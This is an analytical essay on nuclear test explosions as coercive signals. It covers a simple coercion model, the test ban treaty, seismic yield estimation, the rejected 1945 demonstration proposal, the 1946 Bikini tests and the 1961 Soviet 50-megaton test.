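# Nuclear tests as coercive demonstrations without a target

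## What a test explosion can prove, and what coercion needs

A nuclear test is the explosion of a nuclear device for a purpose other than destroying an enemy target. Governments have conducted more than 2,000 since 1945 but fewer than twelve in the past three decades, according to Robert Floyd, head of the organisation that oversees the test ban treaty (The Korea Times, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, 2026). A test's yield is the energy it releases, measured in kilotons (thousands of tons of TNT) or megatons (millions). The Hiroshima bomb yielded about 15 kilotons.

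A demonstration test is a nuclear explosion that harms no adversary but is intended, at least in part, to influence one. People near the site may still suffer. Tina Cordova, whose family lived downwind of the first test in New Mexico in 1945, told the General Assembly that every generation since had had cancer. Whether the adversary changes its behaviour depends on what the explosion proves and on what makes a threat work.

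### Why states test

Governments test nuclear weapons to check a design, to please an audience at home and to send a message abroad. In *Deterrence and the Handicap Principle*, Rabinowitz (2010) studied India, Pakistan and North Korea, the three states that tested after 1996, and found that each had all three motives and that the message abroad was the most important.

States have less engineering reason to test than it seems. The physicist Steve Fetter, on whose work Rabinowitz relies, concluded in 1987 that a state can build a first-generation bomb and have high confidence in it without a test. Any country able to obtain weapons-grade material can most probably do so. Israel has never openly tested, and other governments still treat its arsenal as real. Rabinowitz infers from this that the decision to test, and its timing, are political.

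That inference goes a little too far. Fetter's finding covers simple designs, and a government may want more certainty than calculation can give, especially if its scientists are inexperienced, as Rabinowitz herself allows. But her point does show how a test can be of little use to a bomb's builders and still give foreign governments a good deal of information. The builders may trust the bomb untested because they have seen the calculations, which foreign governments have not.

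### When a target gives way

Coercion means using a threat to change what another party does. It covers deterrence, which aims to stop another party from doing something it has not yet done, and compellence, which aims to make it give something up or do something it otherwise would not. In *How to Assess Nuclear ‘Threats’ in the Twenty-First Century*, Perkovich (2026) gives the basic form of a threat: A will hurt B if B does not meet A's demand. He adds that real nuclear threats are seldom so clear, often because the leaders who make them have not decided what they would do.

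For A's threat to work, B has to believe three things: that A has a working weapon that can reach its target (capability), that A is willing to carry out the threat despite the consequences for itself (resolve), and that A won't harm B if B complies (assurance). People tend to forget assurance, but without it B has no reason to comply.

A simple condition ties these together. A target yields only if

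C < (p1 − p2) × D

where C is the cost of yielding, D the harm threatened, p1 the believed chance of suffering that harm after a refusal and p2 the believed chance of suffering it after compliance. Capability and resolve both enter p1, which is the chance that the bomb works multiplied by the chance that its owner would use a working bomb. Assurance is the business of p2.

In this invented example, the target puts the chance that the bomb works at 0.60 before a test, and the chance of use, if it works, at 0.02. It trusts the promise of safety completely, so p2 is 0. D is 1,000, in the same unit as C. The expected harm of refusing is therefore 0.60 × 0.02 × 1,000 = 12. A successful test raises the target's estimate of the chance that the bomb works to 0.98, which raises the expected harm of refusing to 19.6. A target whose C is 15 would refuse before the test and give way after it, while one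 whose C is 50 would refuse both times.

| Invented case | Bomb works | Use after refusal, if it works | Use after compliance, if it works | (p1 − p2) × D | Target with C = 15 | Target with C = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0 | 12 | refuses | refuses |
| After the test | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0 | 19.6 | yields | refuses |
| After the test, weak assurance | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 9.8 | refuses | refuses |
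| After the test, no assurance | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 | refuses | refuses |
| No test, greater resolve | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0 | 60 | yields | yields |

In this example, the test changes a target's decision only if its C lies between 12 and 19.6. Belief in the bomb cannot rise above 1, so a test that starts from 0.60 can multiply the expected harm by 1.67 at most. Where outsiders already believe in the weapon, as they do in Israel's case, a test would barely increase the expected harm through belief. The chance of use can rise much further. To change the decision of the target whose C is 50, a tester with a proven bomb would have to raise that chance from 0.02 to a little over 0.05.

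If p2 equals p1, the right-hand side is zero, and no test helps, however large. A target that expects the same harm whether it complies or refuses will not give up anything to comply. A test can even make matters worse if the target reads it as preparation for an attack that is coming anyway.

Deterrence is usually easier than compellence because the target only has to forgo something it does not yet have, which tends to keep C low. The owner's resolve also differs. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017), in *Standoffs*, argue that nuclear threats are believable in self-defence, where the owner's survival may be at stake. In compellence (which they call coercion), they argue, its survival rarely is, and carrying out the threat would do it too much harm. Their statistics on compellent threats support this. They also note that compellence often means taking something, such as territory or hostages, which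 nuclear weapons cannot do. A test does not change what is at stake for the owner, how much carrying out the threat would hurt it, or what the weapons can seize.

The condition leaves out fear. Perkovich accepts the textbook account of risk as probability times consequence, but he thinks leaders who invoke nuclear weapons mostly play on fear, which is not proportional to that product. People may recoil from getting anywhere near a nuclear war even if they think one is very unlikely. If he is right, a test could have more coercive effect on a target than the table indicates. How much more is hard to say, because fear can also lead governments to arm themselves or look for allies.

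### The test ban

A nuclear test harms the state that conducts it partly by drawing international disapproval, most of which is now tied to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT). The treaty bans all nuclear explosions, including those for peaceful purposes. The UN General Assembly adopted it in September 1996 with the support of 158 of its 185 members at the time. By August 2026, 188 states had signed the treaty and 179 had ratified it, according to *UN chief says nuclear tests 'shatter trust,' wants global test ban* (Gungor, 2026).

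The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has still not entered into force. All 44 states listed in its second annex, which had nuclear weapons or the technical potential to make them, must ratify it first. Kommersant's *Что такое ДВЗЯИ*, a Russian explainer on the treaty, counts 35 that have. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed without ratifying, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified the treaty but withdrew its ratification in 2023, which Kommersant explains as a move to put itself on the same footing as the United States.

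For now, the established nuclear powers are held back by moratoria, which are declared halts to testing that no treaty enforces. The United States last exploded a nuclear device in 1992. It has since conducted only "subcritical" experiments, which stop short of a nuclear chain reaction (Tandon, 2026, *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests*).

The ban is legally incomplete but has had more effect politically. In the early Cold War, governments regarded tests as legitimate and prestigious, and the United States alone carried out 433 between 1960 and 1969. A 1963 treaty banned all but underground tests, and a 1974 Soviet-American treaty capped underground weapon tests at 150 kilotons. By June 1998 the UN Security Council was calling on all states, including those outside the CTBT, not to test. Any state that tests now can expect condemnation and sanctions.

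### Costly signals

Rabinowitz argues that sanctions make a nuclear test worth staging, even though they would seem to be a reason not to test.

Rabinowitz's argument starts from the theory of costly signals, which she takes from biology. A costly signal is believable because a bluffer would be unwilling or unable to send it. In 1975 Amotz Zahavi proposed that a peacock's tail attracts mates because only a strong bird can survive the burden of carrying it. He called this the handicap principle. Other biologists, including John Maynard Smith, rejected it until Alan Grafen showed mathematically in 1990 that honest signalling of this kind can be stable. Maynard Smith then built a model in which signals have to be costly when sender and receiver have conflicting interests, but need not be when they do not. Two hostile governments plainly have conflicting interests.

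A nuclear explosion is at least hard to overlook, while less drastic signals sometimes go unnoticed. Perkovich recalls that in 1969 President Nixon secretly raised the alert level of American nuclear forces to frighten Moscow into pressing North Vietnam for concessions, and that neither government appeared to react.

However burdensome a test is, it signals resolve only if resolute governments are more likely to conduct one than bluffing governments. In another invented case, a target thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its opponent is ready to use its bomb. If a resolute government would test nine times in ten and a bluffing one only once in ten, a test should raise the target's estimate to 50 percent. If bluffers would instead test eight times in ten, because tests are popular at home and useful to the engineers, an equally burdensome test should raise the estimate only to about 11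 percent.

It also matters when the sender bears the loss. Some signals use up resources before anyone sees them, such as the plutonium in the device and the money spent on the tunnel. Others are commitments that would hurt the sender to break. A leader who publicly promises to defend an ally and stations troops on the border loses little at first, but a great deal if he later backs down. Such a commitment changes what he will want to do in a crisis, whereas resources already spent do not, because they are gone whether he fights or gives in. A test is almost entirely a signal of the first kind, because the state that conducts it has promised nothing about using its next bomb and so can leave that bomb in storage without breaking a promise.

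Rabinowitz argues that the norms of 1996 added a heavy penalty to testing. India, Pakistan and North Korea mostly expected punishment and tested anyway. By accepting it, she argues, they showed determination, and so gained credibility "independently of any possible technological or domestic gains". A test in 1962 could not have shown this, because nobody imposed sanctions for testing then. Awkwardly, governments that punish testing to enforce the norm also give the tester a way to show determination. Her remedy is to make the punishment last long enough that testing is not worth it.

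A government that accepts frozen loans and lost trade in order to test has shown that it can tolerate sanctions, but not that it is ready to fight a nuclear war in which it might lose its cities. Many governments would accept sanctions but not nuclear war, so the target learns little about the chance of use, the 0.02 in the example. It does learn that further sanctions are unlikely to work. That is useful to Washington if it is the target and is deciding whether to continue sanctions or negotiate, and Rabinowitz interprets North Korea's 2006 test in much this way. Her theory is more convincing as an account of bargaining over sanctions than of deterrence between neighbours.

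Her own evidence raises a second doubt. She reports that Pakistan's leaders expected commercial interests to wear the sanctions down quickly. If a state that tests expects the sanctions to weaken, and its adversary knows this, then the sanctions are a smaller handicap than they appear.

### How outsiders check a test

In the example a test lifts belief in the bomb from 0.60 to 0.98. This can happen only if the target is able to confirm that a nuclear explosion took place and to judge how big it was. For underground tests the main evidence is seismic. An explosion pushes the rock outward in every direction, whereas an earthquake comes from rock slipping along a fault, and the two leave different patterns of waves. From the first waves to arrive, seismologists calculate a body-wave magnitude, mb, and convert it to a yield Y in kilotons with a formula of the form

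mb = a + b log₁₀ Y

The constants a and b depend on the site. Sikka (2009), in *On Yields of May 11, 1998 Indian explosions*, gives two versions:

- mb = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y for Shagan, a Soviet test area in Kazakhstan;
- mb = 3.93 + 0.89 log₁₀ Y for granite at the American site in Nevada and the French one at Hoggar in the Algerian Sahara.

One kiloton thus produces a magnitude of 4.45 at Shagan and 3.93 in the granite of the other two sites. Part of the difference comes from the rock around the device, which affects how much of the energy becomes seismic waves. The rest arises because waves leaving Shagan pass through colder, stiffer rock deep below and lose less energy. *Remote monitoring of weak aftershock activity with waveform cross correlation* (2016) uses a rule of thumb, magnitude 5 for about ten kilotons in hard rock, which falls between the two formulas.

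The choice of formula can greatly change the estimated yield. In his paper defending India's own account of its 1998 tests, Sikka objects that an earlier team applied the Shagan formula to them and got only 12 kilotons. That result implies a magnitude of about 5.26, which the granite formula converts to about 31 kilotons. Sikka argues for about 60 kilotons, which the granite formula gives only at a magnitude near 5.5. He supports his estimate by comparing the spectrum of the Indian waves with that of an explosion of near 60 kilotons at Hoggar. The formula therefore explains part of the disagreement, and the magnitude reading has to explain the rest. Because the magnitude scale is logarithmic, a reading that is 0.2 too high nearly doubles the estimated yield with the Shagan constants.

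A tester can weaken a bomb's signal by burying the bomb deeper than is needed to contain the blast. The depth needed grows with the cube root of the yield. In hard rock it is about 100 metres for one kiloton, according to *Seismic events found by waveform cross correlation* (2021), and so about 1,000 metres for 1,000 kilotons. Outsiders also have to estimate the actual depth, and comparing the recorded waves with computed ones gives them a range of values.

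Seismic waves cannot show whether an explosion was nuclear, because enough conventional explosive will shake the ground in the same way. American researchers recently blew up a tunnel with conventional explosives to imitate a nuclear test (Trevithick, 2026, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*). Radioactive gas, chiefly short-lived forms of xenon, is better proof, and it can seep out of the ground and drift long distances. American intelligence agencies confirmed North Korea's first test from air samples. A well-sealed tunnel may release no gas, so a tester who wants to convince people has some reason to seal it less carefully.

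The CTBT's worldwide network for this work, the International Monitoring System, is already running although the treaty is not in force. In February 2026, 307 of its 337 planned facilities were certified. The network records seismic waves, underwater sound, very low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases. The treaty's organisation in Vienna, CTBTO (2026), puts the system's detection threshold at about 500 tons of TNT, roughly 3 percent of the Hiroshima bomb, and says the network detected all six North Korean tests. Rudaw reported that Floyd conceded his organisation is "way less confident" below that level.

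The gap below 500 tons is useful mainly to a state that wants to test in secret. Such a state can also muffle, or "decouple", an explosion by firing the device in a large underground cavity. American officials allege that China did this in 2020, which China denies. The treaty provides further ways to check small explosions, but the CTBTO points out that nobody can use them until the treaty enters into force.

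A state that tests a nuclear device as a demonstration wants the explosion to be detected and can simply fire a bigger device. But outsiders measure the yield themselves and may publish a lower figure than the state announced, as American analysts did after the Indian and Pakistani tests. Seismometers also cannot show other things the state may want to prove, such as whether the device would fit on a missile or how many more it has. India's scientists say they analysed radioactive traces in rock from the test site and established that their thermonuclear device had worked, but foreign governments cannot drill there for their own samples.

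## The demonstration rejected in 1945 and the Bikini tests of 1946

On 11 June 1945, five weeks before the first nuclear test, in New Mexico, a committee of seven scientists finished a secret paper for the US government on how to reveal the new weapon. The paper proposed a demonstration test. The physicist James Franck chaired the committee, which included Leo Szilard. Its members worked at the Chicago laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme.

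### The Franck Report

In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) advised against a surprise attack on Japan and suggested that the United States first show the bomb to representatives of all the United Nations "on the desert or a barren island". In June 1945 "the United Nations" still meant the countries allied against Germany and Japan, so the proposed audience did not include the Japanese.

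The scientists were mainly concerned with what would happen after the war. They expected other countries to build atomic bombs within a few years, because the physics was widely known and the United States could not monopolize the world's uranium. The United States would be at a disadvantage in an arms race because so much of its population and industry was in a few cities. They thought the best protection was an international agreement with real controls, and that only mistrust could prevent one. A country that had secretly built such an indiscriminate weapon and suddenly used it would struggle to convince others that it wanted the weapon abolished. After a demonstration it could say, "You see what weapon we had but did not use."

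Franck and colleagues wanted a demonstration to make a promise more believable, whereas governments usually stage such tests to make threats more believable. The explosion would prove America's capability, and sparing Japan's cities would be evidence that America could be trusted to keep a treaty.

They thought the United States could still drop the bomb on Japan after a demonstration if the United Nations and the American public agreed, perhaps with an ultimatum telling Japan to surrender or at least evacuate a certain region. But they doubted that the first bombs would break Japan's will, since ordinary air raids would already have burned most of its big cities. That doubt also weakens the case for a demonstration as a way to end the war, because if losing another city might not persuade Japan's leaders to surrender, an explosion over an empty desert would probably be even less persuasive.

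The scientists also argued that if international control looked unlikely, the United States should probably postpone even a harmless demonstration, because the arms race would begin in earnest "not later than the morning after" it. Without a demonstration, other governments would join the race reluctantly and without knowing that the weapon worked. The scientists thought others might need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight to ten to catch up fully. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

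### The official answer

The Interim Committee, a small group that advised Secretary of War Henry Stimson on atomic policy, had already rejected the idea of a demonstration. According to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the bomb's development, the physicist Ernest Lawrence suggested over lunch on 31 May that one might persuade Japan to surrender. The others objected that the bomb might be a dud, that the Japanese might shoot down the plane or move American prisoners into the area, and that the weapon would lose its shock value.

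The Franck Report reopened the question. The physicist Arthur Compton passed it to Stimson on 12 June, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb's power, ahead of Hiroshima* (2016), and Stimson asked the committee's Scientific Panel of Compton, Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer for its opinion. On 16 June the panel replied in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1945) that "we can propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war" and that it saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. It also wanted Washington to tell Britain, Russia, France and China about the weapon before using it, and to ask them how it could help improve international relations. On 21 June the Interim Committee sided with the panel and, as *The Manhattan Project* reports, recommended using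 the bomb as soon as possible and without warning.

The panel judged a demonstration mainly by whether it would end the war, which was not the main reason Franck and his colleagues wanted one. On relations after the war, the panel leaned towards colleagues who expected military use to improve the prospects, and who cared more about preventing war than about abolishing one weapon. It did not explain why no demonstration would work, and it disclaimed any "special competence" in political and military problems, although whether a demonstration would make Japan's leaders surrender is such a problem.

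### Which objections still apply

People still raise the objections of 1945 against harmless demonstrations in general, but several of them depended on the circumstances of that summer.

The risk of a dud was highest on 31 May 1945, when nobody had exploded a nuclear device. Japan would have learned from a public failure that the American weapon did not work. The New Mexico test in July removed much of this worry for the plutonium design, though a bomb dropped from an aircraft can fail in ways that a device on a tower cannot. Every government that has tested since has run some risk of a public failure, but a government can reduce that risk by testing in private first.

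The shortage of bombs was more specific to 1945. The United States had two ready in early August and expected a third within weeks, so a demonstration would have used up a large part of its arsenal. Any country with only a few bombs has the same problem, which lessens as the arsenal grows. The United States still had this problem to some extent a year later, when General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, opposed a further test partly because he did not want it to distract from building the stockpile.

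Japan could have interfered with a demonstration, by moving prisoners to the site or attacking the plane, only if the United States had announced it and held it over Japanese territory. Neither could have happened at a desert or island under American control, but Japan's leaders would then have had to rely on other people's accounts of the explosion.

In any demonstration test, the people who decide whether to give in are rarely the people who watch the explosion. Even if Japan had sent its own scientists to watch, they would still have had to convince a wartime government. Foreign experts can now use seismometers to confirm a test without being invited, but they still have to explain to their leaders what it means.

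A demonstration might fail to shock because it lacked surprise, which only the first atomic bomb could bring, or because an explosion in an empty place shows very little of what the same bomb would do to a city. The second problem applies to any harmless demonstration, and the 1946 Bikini tests provided good evidence for it.

### Whether officials seriously considered it

Historians disagree about how seriously the government considered a demonstration. Stimson defended the decision to bomb Japan in *Harper's Magazine* in February 1947. The U.S. Army Center of Military History's *Decision To Use the Atomic Bomb* (1957) notes that his explanation did not silence critics, and that later accounts by others involved added facts but did not end the controversy.

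Some evidence suggests that officials considered a demonstration. The Nuclear Museum, citing the historian Robert Norris, lists six options under consideration in 1945, including a demonstration before observers and one against a military target. Members of the Interim Committee discussed the idea in May, and the Scientific Panel reported on it in June.

The May discussion took place over lunch, and the panel replied within days in a two-page note that discussed a demonstration in only a few lines. Franck brought the report to Washington on 12 June but did not get to see Stimson. According to the Nuclear Museum, an aide falsely told him that Stimson was away. Military censors later inked out parts of the report. One changed "million" to "thousand" in the scientists' statement that the bomb was a million times more destructive than a rocket bomb.

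Officials clearly knew of the option and considered it before rejecting it, but they probably did not weigh it seriously. None of these documents shows anyone working out where to hold a demonstration, who would watch it and what to tell Japan beforehand, so officials had no actual plan to compare with an attack.

### Operation Crossroads

In July 1946 the United States did explode atomic bombs in front of foreign observers, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. By then it had destroyed two Japanese cities with atomic bombs, so it could no longer say that it had a terrible weapon but had chosen not to use it.

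The Bikini tests, code-named Operation Crossroads, grew out of a dispute between the armed services. Documents in the National Security Archive's *Operation Crossroads 70 Years Later* (2016) show that Army Air Force leaders, who thought navies were becoming obsolete, proposed in August 1945 to sink captured Japanese warships with atomic bombs. Navy leaders saw a threat to their service's future but believed that ships could adapt. In October Admiral Ernest King proposed his own plan for explosions in the air and under water, and President Truman approved the tests in January 1946. Their primary purpose, according to the official directive quoted by The Spectator (1946), was to measure what an atomic bomb does to ships and military equipment at various distances, which the Navy would have wanted to know regardless of the Soviet Union.

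More than 42,000 people took part in the 1946 Bikini tests. The target fleet had over 90 vessels, including aircraft carriers, battleships, submarines and captured German and Japanese warships. The Navy moved 167 islanders off the atoll to clear the site. The islanders thought they would soon return, but contamination from a much larger test in 1954 made Bikini uninhabitable.

On 1 July a bomber dropped a Nagasaki-type bomb over the fleet in a test called Able. It yielded 23 kilotons and missed its aiming point by 1,500 to 2,000 feet, according to the board that evaluated the tests for the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The explosion sank five ships and damaged about 40 others. Reporters on ships 20 miles away thought it was close to a dud. One of Groves's aides, who watched from about the same distance, wrote that the heat, blast and sound were "only faintly perceptible".

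Baker, detonated under water on 25 July, had about the same yield. It threw up a column of a million tons of water and eventually sank nine ships, including a battleship and an aircraft carrier. The falling spray made many of the surviving ships too radioactive to board for any useful length of time, even four days later. Commanders soon had to abandon their attempt to clean the fleet.

The visible damage at Bikini did not show how deadly the bombs were. The evaluation board concluded that radiation from Able would have killed everyone on ships within a mile. Admiral William Blandy, who ran the operation, told reporters that most of the crews would have been killed or disabled, but the ships had no crews and most of them were still afloat. The detailed findings stayed secret. The Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Operation Crossroads* (1946) reported that Americans came away from Able with the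 impression that the bomb was "Not so much," in words attributed to a Russian observer.

Before the Bikini tests, the Federation of American Scientists warned that the number of ships sunk would be a bad measure of the bomb, because the bomb's radius of total destruction might contain only one or two ships. Oppenheimer also told Truman beforehand that the tests dealt with a trivial question, because the weapon's real effectiveness lay in bombing cities.

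### The Baruch Plan and the foreign observers

While the Navy was preparing its tests, the United Nations was discussing how to control atomic energy. On 14 June 1946, seventeen days before Able, the American delegate Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. It built on the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, a State Department proposal to put atomic energy under an international authority. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, Baruch added compulsory inspections and sanctions against violators. No country would be able to veto punishment. The United States would share its knowledge in stages and keep its bombs until the control system was in place.

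Some Americans thought the tests would spoil the UN talks. Senator Scott Lucas criticised a "grandiose display of atomic power", and Truman moved the first explosion from 15 May to 1 July because it would have clashed with the talks. James Conant, the president of Harvard and a wartime government adviser, argued instead that the Russians were more likely to accept effective control if America stayed strong and continued to make bombs.

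The State Department invited every other member of the UN commission to send observers, and 22 came, including two from the Soviet Union. Officially, they were there to see that the tests were defensive. After Baker, the State Department also had film of the explosion sent to Moscow and to the peace conference in Paris. TIME reported that about 150 minor officials and military attachés watched it in Paris, and that the senior delegates were too busy to attend.

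Crossroads was therefore a demonstration test mainly in how the government presented it. The explosions took place for the Navy's reasons, but the guest list and the film suggest that officials also wanted other governments to take notice. There is less evidence that they meant to pressure Moscow. The National Security Archive says only that officials "may well have" seen the tests as strengthening their position, and Truman's postponement suggests that he also saw them as a diplomatic nuisance.

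### How the Soviet Union responded

The two Soviet observers were Mikhail Mescheryakov, a physicist, and Simon Alexandrov, who was in charge of uranium for the Soviet bomb project. Both sent reports to Moscow, and officials worked them into a memorandum for the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. According to the historian David Holloway, whom the archive cites, the comments on the first test expressed "general disappointment with the results of the explosion".

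Alexandrov was blunter on board the observers' ship, where he lectured Paul Galtsoff, a Russian-born American biologist, on the night after Baker. The *Interview with Dr Paul S Galtsoff* (1946) records Alexandrov's claim that the tests were only a show to frighten the Soviets. He said the first test had flopped, forcing Washington to compromise over the disputed city of Trieste, and that Soviet planes could easily bomb Buffalo, Pittsburgh and Denver. Galtsoff suspected that Alexandrov was using him to pass a bluff to the American government, so these remarks are weak evidence of what Moscow thought. The report to Molotov is better evidence because it was not written for Americans. Even Alexandrov accepted that the bomb was very powerful, as one would expect a year after Hiroshima, so the Bikini tests could prove little more about capability.

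The Soviet observers told an American on the ship that the Baruch Plan left the United States too powerful. When he reminded them that the United States had offered to destroy its bombs, they answered, "But we don't believe you." More explosions could not convince them that the United States would keep its promise.

Moscow publicly presented the tests as a threat. The Evening Star's *Undersea atomic test scheduled by Blandy for July 25 at Bikini* (1946) ran alongside a report of a Moscow radio broadcast the day before. The commentator, I. Lemin, called the tests "atomic diplomacy" and a stimulus to an arms race. He also repeated a remark from American naval circles that fewer ships had sunk than expected.

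The tests do not appear to have produced any Soviet concession. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, had answered Baruch with a rival proposal on 19 June, twelve days before Able, and the Soviet government remained opposed to Baruch's plan afterwards. In October Molotov told the General Assembly that the plan was meant to preserve the American monopoly, and warned that other countries might answer atomic bombs with their own. The closest thing to a concession came in November, when Stalin let Molotov propose permanent international inspection. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* links this change to American criticism that the Soviet position lacked any means of control, and to a Soviet scientific adviser who had made the same point in October. In December the UN commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes, with the Soviet Union and Poland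 abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then blocked the plan.

Stalin had ordered a crash effort to build the bomb in August 1945, within weeks of Hiroshima, so Crossroads did not start the Soviet programme. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. The tests may have reinforced Stalin's determination, but the programme already had top priority, so any extra effect is difficult to detect.

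The Soviet Union did learn something from its invitation to Bikini. On his return to San Francisco, Alexandrov told reporters that his country would hold its own test and invite foreign observers, but he withdrew the statement the next day. No foreign guests attended the first Soviet test in August 1949. Lavrentii Beria, who oversaw the programme, had insisted on copying the American plutonium design. Immediately after the explosion, he reportedly telephoned Mescheryakov, who had seen the American explosions at Bikini, to ask whether this one had looked the same.

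## The Soviet 50-megaton test of 1961

On 30 October 1961 a Soviet aircraft dropped a 50-megaton bomb over Novaya Zemlya, in the Arctic. No country has exploded a bigger one. According to *An unearthly spectacle* (Wellerstein, 2021), it was more than 3,300 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb and accounted for about a tenth of the total yield of all nuclear tests. Russians and Americans now call it the Tsar Bomba, or "emperor bomb". The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced the explosion in advance, during a dispute with the West over Berlin.

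### Khrushchev's position in mid-1961

The United States, Britain and France had kept troops in West Berlin, deep inside communist East Germany, since the Second World War. Khrushchev wanted a German peace treaty that would end the occupation and make West Berlin a demilitarised "free city". The Western powers would then have had to ask East Germany for access. American leaders objected that they would lose their air corridor and other routes into the city, as Khrushchev acknowledged in the Wilson Center's *Summary of Comments by N. S. Khrushchev* (1961), dated 1 August. In June he had threatened to sign a treaty with East Germany before the end of the year.

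President Kennedy responded in July by announcing, in a speech reproduced by Alpha History, that he would double and then triple draft calls and spend another $1.8 billion on non-nuclear weapons. According to the National Security Archive, he and senior White House officials also briefly considered a limited nuclear strike on Soviet military targets in case the crisis turned violent.

The Soviet Union had a huge army but could do little direct damage to the United States. It had tested intercontinental missiles but deployed very few, while the Americans had many times more nuclear weapons and based a good number of them around the Soviet borders. Wellerstein thinks this weakness made Khrushchev desperate to appear tough, especially to Kennedy, whom he considered weak.

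Neither side had tested a nuclear weapon since a moratorium began in 1958. According to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), Moscow announced in March 1958 that it was stopping, and in August President Eisenhower offered to stop for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. After a last rush of tests that autumn, the three governments opened talks in Geneva on a permanent ban. The talks stalled over inspections. At the rally in June 1961 where he made his threat about the peace treaty, Khrushchev said he would resume testing as soon as the United States did, but the Soviet Union resumed first.

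### From the July meeting to the explosion

On 10 July Khrushchev called in the scientists from Arzamas-16, the main Soviet weapons laboratory, and told them tests would resume in the autumn. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Big Ivan, The Tsar Bomba (“King of Bombs”)*, he cited the worsening international situation, and the scientists had not expected the order. Andrei Sakharov, the senior designer, objected that more tests were unnecessary. Khrushchev replied that he would be "a jellyfish" if he listened to people like Sakharov.

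In his memoirs, Khrushchev claimed that the scientists and the military had pressed him to test. The military may well have done so, but Sakharov objected, so not all the scientists were in favor.

Accounts of who first suggested a 100-megaton bomb differ. Wellerstein thinks that Khrushchev asked for ideas and that one of the scientists, perhaps Yuri Trutnev, proposed it. Khrushchev was delighted and reportedly said, "Let the 100-megaton bomb hang over the capitalists like a sword of Damocles!"

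The designers had their own motives. They had read speculation in the foreign press about even larger bombs, and they had found the casing of a 20- to 30-megaton bomb that the government had cancelled in the 1950s. Sakharov wanted to set a record so high that nobody would ask for another series of atmospheric tests.

The designers had 16 weeks, so they replaced much of the usual mathematical analysis with estimates. Around mid-October a colleague, Evsei Rabinovich, became convinced that the bomb would not work. Sakharov disagreed but could not prove him wrong, so he altered the design to reduce the margin of error. American officials in 1945 had worried that a bomb announced in advance might be a dud. Khrushchev accepted that risk with an untested design that his scientists were still changing.

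Khrushchev released the news in stages. On 30 August the Soviet government announced that it was abandoning the testing moratorium and said it had designs for bombs of 20, 30, 50 and 100 megatons. It blamed the United States, which it said was about to resume underground testing. At about the same time John McCloy, Kennedy's disarmament adviser, reported that Khrushchev had told him the Soviet Union would have to test a 100-megaton bomb to learn whether the design worked. The new test series began on 1 September, with several explosions a week and yields of up to 12.5 megatons by mid-October.

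Sources disagree on when the plan for the biggest test became public. The Nuclear Weapon Archive dates the announcement to 1 September and Wellerstein to 17 October, when Khrushchev opened the Soviet Communist Party's 22nd Congress. Earlier statements had made such a test look likely, but in the October speech Khrushchev gave a yield and an approximate date, saying he expected to finish the series by the end of the month with a 50-megaton hydrogen bomb. He said the country also had a 100-megaton bomb but would not explode it, because "we are likely to break our own windows", and the delegates applauded.

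On 27 October the UN General Assembly responded with a one-sentence resolution, *Continuation of suspension of nuclear and thermo-nuclear tests and obligations of States* (1961), which "solemnly appeals" to the Soviet government not to explode a 50-megaton bomb in the atmosphere before the end of the month. The vote was 87 to 11, according to the Monthly Catalog's *Disarmament document series*.

Three days later the bomb fell by parachute and exploded about 13,000 feet above the island. The fireball grew to nearly six miles across and the cloud rose about 40 miles. The explosion destroyed every building in a settlement 34 miles away. It also cut off radio contact, so the commanders had to wait 40 minutes to find out how well the bomb had worked. Some delegates from the congress watched from an aircraft several hundred kilometres away. Cameramen made a film for Khrushchev to show to party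 officials and foreign visitors.

Foreign governments could not miss the explosion, but they would have underestimated its size from seismometer readings alone. The US Geological Survey gave it a magnitude of only 5.0 to 5.25, which corresponds to between 16 and 30 kilotons under the formula for granite used earlier for underground tests. The magnitude was low because a bomb that explodes high in the air passes little of its energy to the ground.

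The Americans used Khrushchev's advance notice to organise an emergency programme, code-named Speedlight, and collected data from much closer. They estimated the yield at 57 megatons. Khrushchev repeated that figure in his memoirs, although Russian sources since 1991 have consistently given 50.

### Why the bomb exploded at half yield

A hydrogen bomb uses a fission explosion to set off nuclear fusion. In most designs, neutrons from the fusion then split atoms of uranium-238 packed around the fuel, and this fission produces at least half of the yield and most of the radioactive fallout. Sakharov replaced the uranium with lead. This cut the total yield from 100 megatons to 50, and the Nuclear Weapon Archive estimates that the fission yield fell from about 51.5 megatons to 1.5.

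Sakharov was uneasy about fallout. In 1958 he had calculated that every megaton exploded in the atmosphere, even by a "clean" bomb that relied mostly on fusion, would cause about 6,600 early deaths. These deaths would occur around the world over 8,000 years, as people absorbed radioactive carbon created by the explosion. At that rate the full design would have killed 660,000 people, and the version he tested would kill about 330,000. By his reckoning, an atmospheric test meant only as a demonstration would still kill some of the adversary's people.

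Khrushchev had joked about broken windows, and even at half yield the explosion broke some up to 560 miles away. He had told the congress that the smaller explosion would test the "triggering device" of the full bomb. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, the test did prove the complete design, because the parts Sakharov changed were not the ones in doubt.

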